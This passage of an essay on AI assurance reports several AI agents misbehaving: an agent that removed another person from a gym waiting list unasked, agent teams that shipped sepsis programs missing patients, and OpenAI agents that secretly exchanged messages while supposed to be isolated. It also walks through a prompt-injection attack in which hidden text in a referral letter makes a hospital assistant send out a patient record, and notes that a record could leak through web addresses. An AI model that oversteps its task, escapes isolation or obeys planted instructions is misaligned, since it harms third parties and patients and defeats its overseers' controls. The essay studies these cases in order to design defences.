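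*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists settings that can change what an AI product does while the model stays the same. They include the supplier's standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the databases the model can search and its memory of earlier conversations. An auditor may examine one combination of settings while customers use another. Suppliers can change most of these settings at any time, and they often replace the model too.

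The assistant's inputs are also harder to test than those of a payment terminal, which accepts a few kinds of message in a fixed format. The assistant accepts any letter that anyone can write, so testers can only try a sample.

It is also hard to specify what the assistant should do. A referral letter may legitimately ask the hospital to send test results to the patient's new doctor, and the hidden instruction was also a request in a letter to send a record somewhere. Whether the assistant should comply depends on who wrote the request, whether the patient agreed and who owns the address, and the assistant may not be able to tell any of this from the letter alone.

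One response is to narrow the task. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to fully evaluate their risks without defining the conditions they are meant to work in. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, whose developers state the types of road, weather and other conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. A hospital could similarly limit its assistant to referral letters from registered practices. The assistant would be less useful, but testers would have a much better idea of what to test.

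Car makers have also tried the opposite approach, analysing a part before they know where it will go. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a flat electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only or to an axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

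### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 Normal Tech essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives its answer in the title. Its main example is phishing. A phishing e-mail may just ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing e-mails only by refusing to write e-mails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in scanners that check incoming mail.

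They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. They also say their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider it useless to test models or train them to behave well. O'Keefe's position is more practical for the hospital. Settings on a mail server can limit what the assistant sends, but someone has to test the model to find out how readily it obeys a stranger's instructions.

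Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a news report of an August 2026 case in which both the model and the system failed. An Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user hadn't asked for this and told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. Lu and Bengio class the agent's choice of method as a failure of the model and the missing check as a failure of the system, and fixing either would have protected the person at the front.

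The same paper, published in September 2026, proposes treating the boundary of assurance as relative. What is assured can be a model alone, or an agent that already includes a model, software and safeguards. Once someone has added further controls and assured the result, it can become a component of a larger system. The supplier might assure the model together with its instructions and filters, and the hospital would then treat the assistant as one component alongside its mail server and records database. If a regional health network later connected several hospitals, each hospital's system would become a component of the network.

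This makes the dispute less important, because assessors no longer have to choose one correct level. But they still need a way to combine results from different levels, and Lu and Bengio don't report a test of their design. The theory of composition shows that someone at each level still has to check whether the new surroundings satisfy the component's assumptions.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams, using five Anthropic models. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split each task into eight pieces and handed them out.

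In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to catch 95% of them, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

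With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A customer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

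Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they tried to fix it less often. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They also relied on another AI model to identify these behaviours in the agents' records. For the news task, the same analysis consistently explained the gap for only one model.

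Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one programmer responsible for the program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, teams with both measures scored about 32 points higher than ordinary teams, which was slightly better than single agents.

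The study covers only Anthropic's models, and its programming tasks forced a choice between safety and cost. The results show which the teams tended to choose, but not how often they would cause harm in ordinary work.

Agents may also interact when their operator believes they can't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during an evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. An approval based on the assumption that each agent worked alone would not have covered what they did together.

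### Four levels of audit for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the companies that develop the most capable AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long an audit lasts and how much the auditors may see.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one AI system; some internal information | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
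| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key AI systems, with safeguards removable; internal records and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

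Like an EAL, an AAL indicates how rigorously something was checked, not how well it did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that customers are using the model that was examined, but still assumes the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, partly through remote attestation of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of such AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

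They prefer to audit the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can be misleading. A developer may protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a riskier model internally, or while the computers that store the model's weights are easy to break into. But even an AAL-4 audit of the company that made the assistant's model would not show whether the hospital lets the assistant send e-mail without approval.

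### A rating that follows the weakest stage

A method from Carnegie Mellon University is closer to the hospital's situation because it examines one AI system within the organisation that uses it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which assessors interview everyone from managers to the people affected by the AI's decisions, and collect data, code and documents. They then rate five stages: defining the purpose, preparing data, building the model, testing it, and running and monitoring it.

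A stage gets a 1 if the assessors lacked the access to judge it, a 2 if it fails basic expectations, a 3 if it meets those but not best practice, and a 4 if it meets best practice. The overall rating is the lowest of the five:

*R* = min(*r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub>, *r*<sub>4</sub>, *r*<sub>5</sub>)

Suppose the hospital's supplier earned a 4 for each of the first four stages, but the hospital monitored the assistant so badly that the last stage got a 2. The average would be 3.6, but the overall rating would be 2, the lowest of the five. This suits security because an attacker needs only one weak point.

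The rule is also crude because it gives every topic in a stage equal weight, and a single topic at the bottom of the scale lowers the stage's rating to 2. A team that kept no record of its decisions would therefore get the same overall rating as a team with no way to switch off a harmful model. Even good ratings for every stage don't rule out a problem that arises between stages.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Kim and colleagues tried it on two tools: a retired one for labelling business documents and one still being tested for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people but did not collect the data, performance results or documentation, so they tried only half of the method. Six experts generally found the approach sound, though one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

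### Cost, access, independence and age

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an independent audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million a year for the upper levels. A hospital could not afford this for every supplier, but one audit of a developer can serve all its customers, much as one chip certificate serves many card makers. The hospital would still have to pay for a check of its own set-up. One of Kim and colleagues' two pilot projects had ended in "building something that no one was asking for", and they suggest assessing a project before anyone builds it, when mistakes are cheapest to correct.

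Companies may also refuse to give auditors access. One of the experts, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment. Auditors can protect trade secrets by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers. If a company refuses, Kim and colleagues' lowest rating at least makes the refusal visible. Customers with enough bargaining power could make access a condition of buying.

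Even a cooperative company can limit what outsiders learn. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand full records of agents' work, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from the published report. METR said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported.

Auditors' independence is a problem because the company under examination usually pays, as it does for Common Criteria evaluations and SOC 2 reports. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with companies they had audited. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. These rules would help, but auditors also face pressures that aren't financial. METR accepted no fee from OpenAI, only free use of its models. It still acknowledged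 that it had made some decisions about the report's wording partly because it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

Finally, an audit of AI can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for changed settings. This makes customers less likely to rely on an old finding, but someone still has to repeat the tests after each important change.

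### Assurance cases

An audit report gives conclusions, but buyers also need to know how those conclusions apply to their own systems. An assurance case is a structured argument that shows this. It starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each, with reasons why that evidence is sufficient.

The safety case is the best-established kind of assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that other industries with dangerous equipment have since adopted them. Some AI developers now include safety cases in their policies.

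A safety case can become what critics call "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues see this danger in much of the work on AI, where researchers concentrate on justifying a finished model's release. In the older industries, engineers are supposed to start the case during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that gives evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two.

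They also object to separate cases for separate stages of development, because decisions at one stage affect the others. McDermid and colleagues do divide the argument into modules, one for the system in use and others for the models inside it. Ibrahim Habli helped write both papers, and the two positions are compatible. In the modular version, the argument about the whole system determines what each model has to achieve, so a model's module is not meant to stand on its own.

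### An assurance case for the hospital

The hospital's top claim could be that "when the assistant handles referral letters at this hospital, patient records reach only people entitled to see them." The table divides this claim into nine smaller ones and matches them with the four documents the buyers received.

| Claim | Supporting document | What the hospital still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
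| A thief can't extract the keys in the server's chip | Common Criteria certificate | Did the server's manufacturer follow the chip's guide? |
| Encryption protects records in storage and on the network | FIPS 140 validation | Does the assistant use this module for every record, in approved mode? |
| Only authorised employees of the host can reach the server | SOC 2 report | Is the period recent, and did the accountant test the subcontractors' controls? |
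| The supplier assesses the risks before it changes the assistant | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Is the assistant in scope, and which risks did the supplier accept? |
| The assistant can open only the records a letter concerns | None | What can its account open? |
| Text in a letter can't make the assistant send out a record | None | How often does it obey hidden instructions in this set-up? |
| Records go only to approved recipients | None | Does anything block other addresses? |
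| Staff notice and stop a wrong disclosure | None | Does anyone read messages before they go out? |
| The hospital repeats its checks after every important change | None | Who tells it about a new model or new instructions? |

The first four claims are necessary, because the top claim would fail if a thief could copy the keys or the host's employees could browse the records. But the attack through the referral letter exploited the claims that had no support.

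The claim about text in letters is the hardest to establish. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 letters with hidden instructions and it obeys none of them. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the rate is probably below 1% for letters of that kind. But an attacker can write a different kind of letter and can keep trying. Even at a 1% failure rate, an attacker who sent 100 letters would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

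The hospital could add a second language model to screen incoming letters. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so the second might miss the same instructions as the first. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the pair look much safer than it is.

It is better to rely less on the model's judgement. The hospital could set its mail server to reject any message from the assistant unless it is going to the patient's registered address or to a practice in the hospital's directory. This rule runs in ordinary software, and a tester can check it by trying to send messages elsewhere. Even if the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction, the record would not reach the outside address by e-mail.

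The rule works only if the assistant can't edit the directory and has no other way to send data out. If it can open web pages, for example, a hidden instruction could make it put part of a record into the web address it requests. The hospital has to list all the assistant's tools and check each one. The assistant could also send a record to an approved practice that has no connection to the patient. Limiting it to the records and recipients connected with the current letter would reduce that risk, provided that ordinary software, rather than the assistant, decides which patient the letter concerns.

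A clerk could also approve each message, but may stop reading closely when there are hundreds to approve. The supplier and the hospital could each assume the other is watching for leaks. Srinivasan and colleagues studied software agents, not hospital staff, but their remedy is sensible here too: one named person should be responsible for the whole path of a record and have the authority to switch off the assistant's access to e-mail.

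With these changes, the hospital could justify confidence in the narrower claim that the assistant can't send records to unapproved addresses. It would have much weaker grounds for claiming that the assistant always chooses the right record and recipient. When the supplier next replaces the model, the hospital will have to repeat the 300-letter test. The mail-server test result will still hold, as long as nobody has changed the server's settings or given the assistant a new tool.
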